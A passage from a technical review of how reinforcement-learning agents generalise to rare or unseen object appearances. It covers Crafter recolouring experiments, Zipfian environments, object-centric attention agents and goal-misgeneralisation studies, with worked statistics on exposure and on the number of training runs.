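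The bottom row is an unseen-appearance shift, and here the agents with memory fall much further. Between 1% and zero exposure, LSTM-CNN drops from 8.2 to 5.8 and LSTM-SPCNN from 8.6 to 6.8, while the scores of the two memoryless agents with the same convolutional layers don't change. Each LSTM agent leads its memoryless counterpart by 0.9 points at 1% exposure, but at zero exposure LSTM-CNN trails by 1.5 and LSTM-SPCNN by 0.9. One possible reason is that an LSTM can carry the effect of an unfamiliar image into later steps, whereas a memoryless agent can go wrong only while a strange object is on the screen. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents, and the memoryless agents' scores also have a problem, described below.

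Even at zero exposure, all the agents score far above the random agent's 1.6. Stanić and colleagues attribute this to chance and to objects whose appearance didn't change, such as water. Hafner's success rates suggest that these don't fully explain the scores. Only drinking, collecting a sapling, planting it, eating the grown plant and waking up involve none of the recoloured objects. An agent that achieved all five in every episode, and everything else as often as the random agent, would score about 2.7. The trained agents scored between 5.8 and 8.0, so they must still have gathered wood or fought zombies fairly often. They may have recognised shapes, or they may have learned to try the interaction button on anything that blocks the way. The inventory could also help, because it shows when hitting an unfamiliar object has produced wood.

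### How many rare objects an agent meets

Percentages hide how little experience a rare variant provides. An average Crafter map holds about 189 trees and 26 cows. Multiplying by the combined share of variants 2 to 4 gives the number of each on a training map:

| Training mix | Share in evaluation variants | Trees per map | Cows per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 75% | 142 | 19.5 |
| 52/16/16/16 | 48% | 91 | 12.5 |
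| 76/8/8/8 | 24% | 45 | 6.2 |
| 88/4/4/4 | 12% | 23 | 3.1 |
| 94/2/2/2 | 6% | 11 | 1.6 |
| 97/1/1/1 | 3% | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With a 97/1/1/1 split, about 45% of maps (0.97^26) start with no cows in an evaluation variant. Nearly every map has at least one tree in an evaluation variant, but the agent sees only the trees it walks past.

Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, during which the agent passes 30 trees and 3 cows. Training for a million steps then takes 5,000 episodes, with 150,000 tree encounters and 15,000 cow encounters. At 1% per variant, the agent meets each rare tree variant 1,500 times but each rare cow variant only 150 times. The drop at 97/1/1/1 could therefore come mainly from the scarcer objects, and a single score for the whole game would not show whether it does.

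Recording encounters directly would be better. Crafter gives the experimenter, but not the agent, the player's position and a map of what each cell contains. If the experimenter adds each object's variant to that map, a program can count how often each variant enters the 9-by-7 window. The experimenter can then set a separate mix for each object. For example, rare variants could make up a larger share of cows than of trees, so that the agent gets similar practice with rare cows and rare trees.

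### How the object-centric agents work

Stanić and colleagues expected agents that process a scene object by object to cope better with changed appearances. Both of their object-centric agents begin with the same four convolutional layers as PPO-SPCNN. PPO-SA then cuts the layers' output into 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels and adds information about each patch's position. An operation called attention sets how much each patch influences the next action.

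The network computes two vectors for each patch i: a key k_i, which serves to judge how relevant the patch is, and a value v_i, which holds the information to pass on. A further learned vector, the CLS token, supplies a query q. The network multiplies q with each key to get a relevance score, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values using those weights:

w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

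output = Σ_i w_i v_i

Here d is the length of the key vectors. If a nearby zombie gets a relevance score of 2 after the division by √d and two patches of grass get 0, the zombie receives 79% of the weight and each patch of grass about 11%. The policy uses the output to choose an action. The experimenters plotted the weights during play and found that PPO-SA attended to trees while it gathered wood, and increasingly to a zombie as the zombie came closer.

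PPO-CA uses 16 larger patches and eight learned vectors called slots. Each slot has its own query, so the slots can gather different information. The policy acts on the average of the eight results.

This design could help with rare variants because the network applies the same weights to every patch. An attention agent can use what it learns from a rare tree in one position at any other, which should let it learn more from a few encounters. In PPO-SPCNN, the large layer after the convolutions has separate weights for every position on the screen, so what it learns from a rare tree on the left may not carry over to one on the right. Sharing weights does not obviously help with a colour that never occurred in training.

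These agents are only loosely object-centric. A Crafter cell is about 7 pixels wide, so PPO-SA's patches don't line up exactly with the objects, and each of PPO-CA's patches covers the area of about five cells. Fixed patches work here partly because all of Crafter's objects are the same size. When Stanić and colleagues let PPO-CA attend to single pixels, so that it had to group them itself, its score on ordinary Crafter fell from 10.0 to 6.9. Making the slots compete for parts of the image, a standard feature of an earlier object-centric model, lowered the score from 10.0 to 7.1.

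### Whether they generalise better

The best evidence for the object-centric agents comes from the 97/1/1/1 split, where PPO-SA scores 9.3, compared with 7.3 for PPO-CNN and 7.7 for PPO-SPCNN. The lead over PPO-SPCNN is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

At zero exposure, most of that lead disappears. PPO-SA scores 8.0 (standard deviation 1.2) and PPO-SPCNN scores 7.7 (standard deviation 0.9). The difference of 0.3 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5. This fits the idea that attention helps an agent learn from few examples but does not help it recognise new colours.

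Stanić and colleagues compare the object-centric agents with the two memoryless baselines, but LSTM-SPCNN is a stronger baseline at low exposure. It scores 9.8 at 94/2/2/2, where PPO-SA scores 9.9, and 8.6 at 97/1/1/1, where PPO-SA's lead of 0.7 is less than twice its standard error. PPO-SA leads by more at zero exposure, 8.0 to 6.8. The evidence for PPO-CA is weaker. Stanić and colleagues say both object-centric agents generalise better than the memoryless baselines in the three hardest settings, but PPO-CA beats PPO-SPCNN only at 97/1/1/1. It scores 0.4 lower at 94/2/2/2 and 0.1 lower at zero exposure.

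Judging by the gap alone would make PPO-SA look better than it is. At 94/2/2/2, its gap is 0.6 and LSTM-SPCNN's is 1.9, but the two play almost equally well on the evaluation mix. The gaps differ because LSTM-SPCNN scores higher on the training mix, 11.7 versus 10.5.

Results on still images are similarly modest. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) tested object-centric image encoders on pictures with unusual textures and backgrounds. Most were competitive with DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, though they output far fewer vectors per image. They scored lower than DINOv2 on a test of compositional reasoning, in which a model must choose the correct caption over one with, for example, swapped attributes.

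### Inconsistencies in the published numbers

PPO-CNN scores 10.5 in training and 7.3 in evaluation at both 97/1/1/1 and 100/0/0/0, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5 in both rows. PPO-SPCNN's averages are also the same in both rows, although its standard deviations differ by 0.1. The evaluation scores of the other four agents all fall by at least 1.2 between these rows. The two matches could be a coincidence, or someone may have copied results from one row to the other.

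The comparison with the object-centric agents depends on these cells. If the 97% figures are wrong, the baselines may have scored somewhere between their results in the neighbouring rows, and PPO-SA's largest lead would shrink. If the 100% figures are wrong, the memoryless agents' scores may have dropped at zero exposure, as the LSTM agents' did. PPO-SA would then have a clearer lead on unseen colours, and memory might no longer appear to hurt performance. Rerunning the two baselines at both settings would show which figures, if any, are wrong.

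The paper also gives two lists of recoloured objects, one with coal and the other with iron in its place. Coal is almost certainly right, because the pictures of the variants include it and the discussion of the results names iron among the objects that do not change. The released code also suggests coal, since it labels the six objects t, c, z, s, u and k. Iron would probably have been labelled i, whereas coal would have needed a letter other than c, which cows would already have taken.

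Smaller discrepancies in the reported scores make fine distinctions in the table unreliable. LSTM-SPCNN's evaluation score at 97/1/1/1 is 8.6 in the table but 8.8 in a heat map of the same results. PPO-CA's score on ordinary Crafter is 11.0 in one place and 10.0 in another, a difference as large as some of the effects under discussion.

### Mixing within an episode or across episodes

CrafterOODapp mixes variants within each episode. An experimenter could instead use one variant throughout each episode and change it between episodes. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) does this in a simulated robot task, where each training episode uses one of 16 objects and one of 16 table appearances.

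The same percentages affect learning differently depending on whether variants are mixed within or across episodes. With 97/1/1/1 inside every Crafter map, an agent can ignore all 5.7 rare trees and cut down some of the other 183. It loses almost no reward by doing so, and therefore has little incentive to learn what a rare tree looks like. If the variants are mixed across episodes, 3% of episodes contain only rare trees, and an agent that ignores them cannot get any wood in those episodes. An unrecognised zombie still attacks, however, so within-episode mixing may teach an agent about rare enemies sooner than about rare resources.

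The two kinds of mixing also differ in when the agent encounters rare trees. The memoryless agents used PPO with a batch of 2,048 steps per update, or about ten 200-step episodes. Under across-episode mixing, about 74% of batches (0.97^10) would contain no rare episode. Under within-episode mixing, with 30 trees passed per episode, a typical batch would include about nine encounters with rare trees.

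Scores are easier to interpret when each episode has a single variant, because the experimenter can score each variant separately and calculate the result for any mix as a weighted average, as in the red and blue forest example. This doesn't work when variants share a map, because the value of recognising a rare tree then depends on how many common ones are nearby. But single-variant episodes could make the test easier for an agent with memory, which could work out the variant from the first tree it meets and adjust for the rest of the episode.

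Variants should be mixed across episodes if the agent is likely to face a new skin for the whole game, and within episodes if it is likely to face a forest with a few odd trees. If trees, cows and zombies all switch together at the start of an episode, the agent never sees a common tree beside a rare cow. Drawing a variant separately for each kind of object keeps the test from accidentally including combinations the agent has never seen.

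### Leaving the common variant out of the evaluation

Because each episode mixes variants, it is important to remove the common one, variant 1, from the evaluation. If variant 1 kept a 25% share, an average map would still have about 47 familiar trees. An agent needs only a few trees to make its tools, so it could ignore the unfamiliar ones and show no drop in performance. Without variant 1, the agent has to use the variants that were rare in training.

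One evaluation score combines three variants of six objects, so a drop from 10 to 7 could mean that the agent is somewhat worse with everything or that it fails completely with one kind of cow. The released code accepts a list of objects to recolour and separate percentages for training and evaluation, so further evaluations are easy to set up. An evaluation that recolours only the trees, or uses variant 2 alone, would locate the problem. The three rare variants are equally rare in every training mix, whereas in a Zipfian mix each variant is rarer than the one before.

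### Choosing recolourings that stay recognisable

A new look must not make an object resemble something else in the game. If recoloured coal looked like ordinary iron, an agent carrying only a wood pickaxe would be right to walk past it, because mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. The evaluation would wrongly record this as a failure.

Crafter makes such collisions easy to create. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) counts 18 textures on the game's map, and three new looks for each of six objects add another 18. The experimenter needs to compare every new picture with all the others at the size the agent sees, about 7 by 7 pixels. Night-time darkness and noise could hide a difference that is plain by day, so the comparison is worth repeating with them applied. The experimenter can also train an agent on the evaluation mix. If it plays as well as an agent trained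 and tested on the original looks, the recolouring has not removed anything the player needs. The 25/25/25/25 row in CrafterOODapp serves roughly this purpose.

How far a new look departs from the original also matters. *SegDAC* (2025), a study of simulated robot tasks, sorts its textures into difficulty levels. An easy texture stays close to the default, such as a darker blue with a simple pattern on a blue object, and harder ones differ more. Grading variants this way would let an experimenter separate the effect of rarity from the effect of strangeness. The experimenter would still need to check for collisions. In one task, the agent has to pick up a red cube and the target is green, so a green cube could be confusing even if the colours were carefully graded.

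### Changing the number of objects instead

A companion set of tests, CrafterOODnum, keeps the original looks and changes how many trees, coal deposits, cows, zombies and skeletons there are. Its easy maps have two or four times as many resources and a half or a quarter as many enemies, and its hard maps reverse this. (One caption in the 2022 paper labels the appearance results "CrafterOODnum" by mistake.)

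These tests change the game's difficulty along with the agent's familiarity with it. From the easiest maps to the hardest, the average number of cows falls from about 104 to 6.5 and the number of zombies rises 16-fold. Even an agent that played both perfectly would probably die sooner on the hard maps. An experimenter therefore also needs the score of an agent trained on the hard maps to find out how much of a lower score comes from unfamiliarity. Recolouring avoids this problem as long as the new looks remain distinguishable.

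### Later work on Crafter

Later studies have used Crafter itself more than its recoloured objects. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses LSTM-SPCNN's score of 12.1 on the ordinary game as a baseline. *Mars* (2024) changes the rules, so that cows may be hostile or lava may restore health. It therefore tests whether an agent can give up what it knows about familiar-looking objects, rather than apply that knowledge to objects that look different, as in CrafterOODapp.

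Newer agents score higher than LSTM-SPCNN. A copy of Crafter's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists scores of 14.5, 15.6 and 19.4 after one million steps, and *CrafterDojo* (2025) reports about 98 for an agent trained to imitate expert play, outside the one-million-step limit. The agents in the appearance experiment were therefore far from mastering even the training mix. Their losses at 94/2/2/2 and 97/1/1/1 reflect how much they had learned about rare looks after a million steps. Longer training might reduce those losses, though not necessarily the one at 100/0/0/0.

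Longer runs now take much less time. *Craftax* (2024) includes a reimplementation of Crafter that trains agents orders of magnitude faster, with a few small differences from the original game. Its faster version gives the agent a symbolic description of the map instead of an image. An appearance test needs the pixel version, which runs at about a tenth of that speed.

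## Testing rare appearances separately from common ones

An agent has as many scores as there are evaluation mixes. Stanić and colleagues reported two of them in CrafterOODapp, one for the training mix and one for a mix without the common variant. An experimenter could equally ask how the agent does when all variants are equally common, or when only the rarest one appears. As noted earlier, they are all weighted averages of the same few numbers if each episode contains a single variant. Write p_v for the share of episodes that contain variant v, and J(π; v) for the agent's average score in those episodes:

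J(π; D) = Σ_v p_v J(π; v)

Suppose four tree colours make up 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of episodes, and the agent always succeeds with the first three and always fails with the fourth. Its success rate is 99% on the training mix, 75% when the colours appear equally often, and 0% on the rarest colour. A researcher who tested only on the training mix could easily mistake the 1% failure rate for noise between training runs.

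The same identity shows that a high overall success rate guarantees little about rare variants. Failures on variant v are only some of the agent's total failures, so p_v (1 − J_v) ≤ 1 − J, where J is the overall success rate and J_v the rate on variant v. Rearranging gives J_v ≥ 1 − (1 − J)/p_v. An overall rate of 0.99 therefore guarantees at least 0.96 on a variant with a 25% share and 0.90 on one with a 10% share, but an agent with that overall rate could still fail every time on a variant with a 1% share.

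### Zipf's Playroom

Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built three environments to measure how agents cope with rare experience. The name comes from Zipf's law, by which the frequency of a word is inversely proportional to its rank. In these environments the item of rank x occurs with probability

p(x) = (1/Z) · 1/x^α

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. At α = 0 all items are equally common, and larger values of α make the distribution steeper.

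Zipf's Playroom is a simulated 3D room with a stock of 50 objects. In its lifting task, the room contains three of these objects, and a written instruction names the one to lift. The agent gets a reward of 1 for lifting that object and 0 for lifting another, and either ends the episode. The task draws objects from a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 3, so a single draw picks the most common object about 83% of the time and one of the ten rarest about 0.009% of the time. The three objects must be different, so drawing the most common one raises the chances of the others on the remaining draws. Still, only about one training episode in 600 contains any of the ten rarest objects, and the instruction names one of them in about one episode in 1,800.

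Chan and colleagues tested the agents on the training mix, a uniform mix of all the objects, and a uniform mix of the rarest 20%. The table shows the results for IMPALA, a training method related to PPO that collects play from many copies of the game at once.

| Task | Training mix | Uniform mix | Rare mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Playroom, putting | 0.987 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
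| Gridworld | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

An agent that lifts one of the three objects at random succeeds a third of the time, so a score of 0.59 is further from mastery than it looks. An agent that recognised 38% of the rare objects and guessed at the rest would also score about 0.59.

Across agents, training scores on lifting ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Six versions of IMPALA with different memories and extra training losses all scored 0.999, so a researcher could not have used training scores to choose among them, yet their scores on rare objects ranged from 0.46 to 0.66. Chan and colleagues add that performance on rare items stays well below what agents achieve after uniform training, so the rare objects are probably not just harder to recognise.

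The uniform mix also mostly tests rare objects. The 40 least common objects account for 80% of its draws but only 0.36% of single draws in training, which helps explain why the uniform score is so close to the rare score.

The weighted-average identity holds here for sets of three objects, but not for single objects. If a room contains a familiar duck, a familiar cup and one unfamiliar object, an agent asked for the unfamiliar object can find it by elimination. In the rare mix, all three objects are rare, so elimination doesn't work. Like the all-blue forest discussed earlier, such rooms almost never occur in training (about one episode in two trillion). To measure the effect of a rare target alone, an experimenter could place it between two common objects and compare the results.

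Results from the putting task are harder to interpret. The agent has to put a named object in a named place, but it trains on this task with only the ten most frequent objects and learns the other 40 by lifting them. Its score on rare objects therefore reflects both their rarity and the difficulty of placing objects it has only lifted before.

### Why the Gridworld drop is partly about memory

Zipf's Gridworld shows the agent a flat map from above. It has 20 fixed maps, each with nine rooms and 20 objects, and the agent sees only the 7-by-7 area of squares around it. A picture of the target appears in the corner of the image, and the agent earns a reward if the first object it touches is the target. A power law with α = 2 determines how often each map appears, and a second one determines how often each object on that map is the target. The rare mix is the four rarest targets on the four rarest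 maps, which together make up about one training episode in 18,000.

On a given map, the agent's starting point and all the objects stay in the same places, so the agent can succeed by memorising a route to each target. It gets few chances to do this on a rare map. It might recognise a rare object and still fail because it never learned which room the object is in. The fall from 0.85 to 0.24 could therefore reflect unlearned routes as well as unfamiliar appearances. Shuffling the objects' positions in every episode would make memorised routes much less useful, and the result would be easier to attribute to appearance.

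The role of memorised routes is easier to see in a later study, *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), which used a smaller version of the game. It had 10 maps with 10 objects each, so the rare mix contained only four pairs of map and target. IMPALA scored 88.3% on the training mix, 41.1% on the uniform mix and 0.0% on the rare one. The paper's own method, run with different settings, scored close to 0, 25, 50 or 75% on the rare mix, as one would expect if an agent either knows the route for a pair or does not.

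(The third environment, Zipf's Labyrinth, skews how often 30 different tasks occur, so its results are not about appearance.)

### A classifier with the same weakness

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions partly determine what it sees. If the agent learns early that one object gives a reward, it may keep pursuing that object and see even less of the others. Chan and colleagues tested whether this explains the failures by comparing an agent with a classifier, which has no control over what it sees.

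The Playroom contained two objects, one on the left and one on the right, and the agent had to approach the one named in the instruction. The classifier used the same encoders as the agent but received only the first image and the instruction, and had to answer "left" or "right". It was trained with the correct answer for every example.

| Learner | Training mix | Uniform mix | Rare mix |
|---|---|---|---|
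| Reinforcement-learning agent | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Classifier | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Guessing is right slightly more than half the time, because either answer counts as correct when the two objects are identical. Both learners were therefore only modestly better than chance on rare objects, and their learning curves were also very similar.

The classifier never explores, moves or waits for a reward, so none of those can explain its failure. It does share the agent's skewed data and encoders. This suggests that the agent struggles in this task to recognise the named object, and that better exploration alone would not fix the problem. The equal scores could still result from two effects that cancel out. Chan and colleagues suggest that the agent's more uneven experience may hurt it, while seeing each object from many angles and distances helps.

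There is also a theoretical reason to expect a classifier to do better in other games. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) shows that standard policy-gradient training, the family that includes IMPALA and PPO, weights each situation by the agent's current probability of acting correctly in it. Situations the agent usually gets wrong therefore count for less, whereas a classifier's training weights all situations equally. For an agent that starts by guessing, this weight begins at 0.5 with two options, so it can at most double, but at 0.1 with ten. In Osband's test on handwritten digits, which has ten options, the classifier learned faster than the policy-gradient agent. A game with many actions could show a difference that the left-or-right task is too simple to expose.

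The Playroom also tests vocabulary. An agent may see a rare object clearly but not know its name. This failure can't occur in a game like Crafter, where the agent doesn't need to know what objects are called. The results therefore probably overstate how much trouble rare appearances alone would cause.

### Replay, reconstruction and memory

Chan and colleagues tried several changes that might help with rare items, including prioritised experience replay. They tested it with R2D2, an agent that learns to predict the future reward of each action and trains on a store of past play. Each stored step has a prediction error, the difference between the future reward the agent predicted and a revised estimate based on the next step. Prioritised replay picks steps with large errors more often. A rare object should produce large errors, so the agent should get more practice with it.

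On the putting task, R2D2's score on rare objects rose from 0.36 to 0.44 with prioritised replay. Its uniform score also rose, from 0.51 to 0.61, so prioritised replay seems to have helped learning in general as much as learning about rare objects. Prioritising surprising steps more strongly made little difference.

Other versions added a self-supervised loss, an extra training goal that needs no reward. In the reconstruction versions, a second network rebuilds the current image, or the image and the instruction, from the agent's memory. This pushes the agent to keep details of what it sees even when they have not yet led to a reward. Another version adapted BYOL, a method that predicts learned representations instead of pixels. The experimenters also replaced IMPALA's usual LSTM memory with a transformer, which uses attention to look back over earlier steps, or with a network that has no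 memory.

| Version of IMPALA | Lifting, uniform | Lifting, rare | Gridworld, uniform | Gridworld, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| LSTM, rebuilding the image | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| LSTM, rebuilding image and instruction | 0.64 | 0.66 | no instructions | no instructions |
| LSTM with BYOL | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Transformer memory | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
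| No memory | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

Rebuilding the image and the instruction raised the rare lifting score by 0.07 and left the uniform score about the same. This is the best sign in these results that a method helped specifically with rare objects. In Gridworld, rebuilding the image improved every score, including the one on the training mix, which rose from 0.85 to 0.99. BYOL lowered scores, which Chan and colleagues think may be because they did not tune it to the problem.

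The memory results show why a score on the uniform mix can't replace a score on the rare mix. In Gridworld, the transformer beats the LSTM by 0.13 on the uniform mix but trails it by 0.02 on the rare mix. The agent without memory also beats the LSTM on the uniform mix, but scores only about half as much on the rare mix.

These figures all come from three runs per agent, and Chan and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences. They report the median run with its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that is nearly useless with so few runs. It equals the distance from the middle run to the nearer of the other two, so it doesn't change however far away the third is. The runs behind the rare lifting scores of 0.59 ± 0.02 and 0.66 ± 0.04 may therefore overlap more than these ranges suggest.

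Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from reconstruction on their four rare pairs, where the score stayed at 0.0%. Their own method gives the agent an episodic memory, a store of situations from past episodes that it can look up when something similar occurs. The method compares the encoder's output for an image with its output for a noisy, partly blanked copy. If the two match poorly, it treats the image as rare and stores it. This agent reached 66.3% on the uniform mix and 25.2% on the rare one. An episodic memory without the rarity filter reached 25.0% on the rare mix, so the filter's benefit appeared among moderately rare pairs. Fernandes and colleagues trained for fewer steps than the original study suggests are needed, and they could not reproduce its results on the full set of maps.

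### Recent evidence from images and robots

The same pattern appears outside games. Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, used reinforcement learning to improve a vision-language model's ability to name squirrel species from photographs. Overall accuracy rose from 57.4% to 59.3%, while accuracy on species with fewer than 20 training images fell from 42.9% to 42.1%. The drop is small for an average of three runs, but accuracy on rare species fell for all four starting models they tried on this dataset, in one case by almost five points.

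Their remedy gives larger updates to species that are both rare and poorly recognised. For each species c it computes

t_c = (n̄/n_c × err_c)^γ

where n_c is the number of training images of that species, n̄ the average number per species, err_c the model's error rate on it before reinforcement learning, and γ a setting that controls how strongly the weights differ. Species whose value is above the median get proportionally larger updates, and the others keep their normal ones. Rare accuracy rose to 48.4% and overall accuracy to 62.7%. Simply showing every species equally often during reinforcement learning did better on the rare ones, at 52.4%, with a slightly lower overall accuracy of 62.0%.

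However, showing rare cases more often did not help in robot control. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to imitate demonstrations of ten tasks, with between 5 and 46 demonstrations per task. The policy succeeded 26.5% of the time without oversampling, and 25.1%, 25.1% and 27.1% of the time with three degrees of oversampling of the rare tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that repeating the same few demonstrations adds no variety. An experimenter whose game generates its levels can add variety by making each extra rare episode a new level.

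Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, looked at what such a policy does when it fails. They placed one object on the left and one on the right, and trained the policy with up to 20 times as many demonstrations for one as for the other. The greater the imbalance, the more often the robot set off towards the common object when the instruction named the rare one. Swapping which object was common reversed the bias. A game-playing agent might likewise respond to a rare-looking enemy as if it were the common thing in that position. Recording which wrong action the agent takes, as well as how often it fails, would help show whether this happens.

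A second experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing appearance. It kept the task and the target object fixed and varied how often different surroundings occurred in training. Success was generally lower in rarer scenes. But the scenes also differed in complexity, so some may have been harder regardless of how often they occurred. Training another policy on equal numbers of each scene, like the equal-shares row in CrafterOODapp, would show how much of the drop comes from rarity. In a game, the experimenter can also swap which variant is common and which is rare.

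## Checking that training settles which feature the agent should follow

An agent in a changed game can lose its skill, for instance by getting stuck or running into enemies, or it can stay skilful but pursue the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*. This can arise when two features always coincide in training, so that following either one earns the same reward.

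If every tree in the forest game is red during training and nothing else is, more practice on these levels would not teach the agent which feature to follow, as with the green trees discussed earlier. Levels with a blue tree next to a red rock could teach it this. Before counting a swing at the red rock as a failure to learn, an experimenter needs to check that training gave the agent some reason to choose the blue tree.

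### Four games with an ambiguous goal

Langosco and colleagues built four such cases by modifying Procgen games. They trained agents with PPO, normally on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and tested them on levels where the two features no longer coincided.

In the experimenters' version of CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When they moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Because an agent can hit a coin by chance, the experimenters also worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin less often than this, so they did not ignore it completely. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, and doing so in a larger share of levels increased this further.

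The agents' estimates of future reward followed yet another feature, the wall at the end of the level. The estimates were highest when the player touched the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the experimenters let the player pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. An experimenter therefore can't rely on an agent's reward estimates to find out what its actions are aimed at.

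In a maze game, agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner still brings an agent close to cheese that lies nearby, so it loses little reward by doing so.

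Keys and Chests reverses the ratio of two objects between training and testing. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys they had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Both objects had appeared in training, so this kind of failure can also occur under a frequency shift.

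Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its skill. They compare two explanations of its path, one in which it was heading for some goal and one in which it was reacting mechanically to what was in front of it. In a small grid world, this method correctly classified a path to the wrong place as goal-directed and an aimless path as not goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. A simpler check is to record which object the agent reaches and how long it takes.

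### Colour against shape

The fourth game comes closest to a test of appearance. The agents trained in mazes where the goal was always a yellow diagonal line, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time (102 cases). Training did not establish whether the goal was yellow things or diagonal lines, so this result is a failure only if the designer wanted lines.

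The agent may often have chosen the gem because it could not see the line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives this as a simpler possible explanation of the result than that these networks favour colour over shape. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, and the largest mazes have 25 cells on each side, so each cell is only 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, lines disappeared from the agent's picture about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time.

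They rebuilt the game with mazes of 5 by 5 cells, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels. An agent on its way to one object accidentally steps on the other about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

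Again, the first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as did most of the first 100. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

Their proposed explanation starts with how the network receives colour. Each image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. The table shows what each grid contains when the background is black.

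| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

When an agent that relies on the red grid faces a green line and a yellow gem, it sees only the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects at equal brightness, and the line has the shape that agent trained on. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore depend on which grid the agent learned to use.

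On black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line. Their choices in that test predicted their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. The red and green lines may have given such different results at first because the original backgrounds were not equally bright in all three grids. That difference disappeared with plain grey backgrounds.

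The explanation is incomplete, though. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the goal appears only in the red grid. When these agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the line and half chose the gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the training goal in the red grid, so agents that had learned the goal's shape from that grid should have chosen the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this result.

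In a later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. On average, the agents followed shape more than colour, but this depended on the object they were trained on. An agent trained on red crosses mainly followed shape, while one trained on red diamonds mainly followed colour. Each training procedure produced only one agent, so either result might change with a new random seed.

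Earlier training also affected the agent's preferences. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. If an experimenter starts with an already trained agent, its old goals can therefore affect the test.

### How many training runs a test needs

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, and it differed from the others just in its random seed.

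Testing one agent on more levels can't reveal variation between training runs. A thousand levels measure that agent's preference precisely, but the next run may produce an agent with a different one. If a behaviour appears in a fraction f of training runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| How common the behaviour is | Chance of seeing it in 3 runs | In 10 runs | In 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
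|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all runs | 88% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 run in 10 | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 run in 512 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 18% | 1,533 |

Training ten agents is enough to notice an even split in which feature they follow, but not to rule out less common behaviour. If none of the ten follows the wrong feature, up to 26% of all agents trained the same way might still do so, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 does, that limit falls to about 3%.

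The results of individual runs are also worth reporting. If half the agents always choose the gem and the other half always choose the line, the agents choose the gem 50% of the time on average, the same as if they all chose at random.

Average scores can also mislead when there are few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs with identical settings on a simulated running robot. The experimenters split the runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). A comparison of two methods with five runs each could easily produce such a difference by chance.

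*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a training method, QED, that makes independently trained agents behave more alike. QED might reduce the number of runs a test needs, but all the agents could still follow the wrong feature.

### How many distinguishing levels training needs

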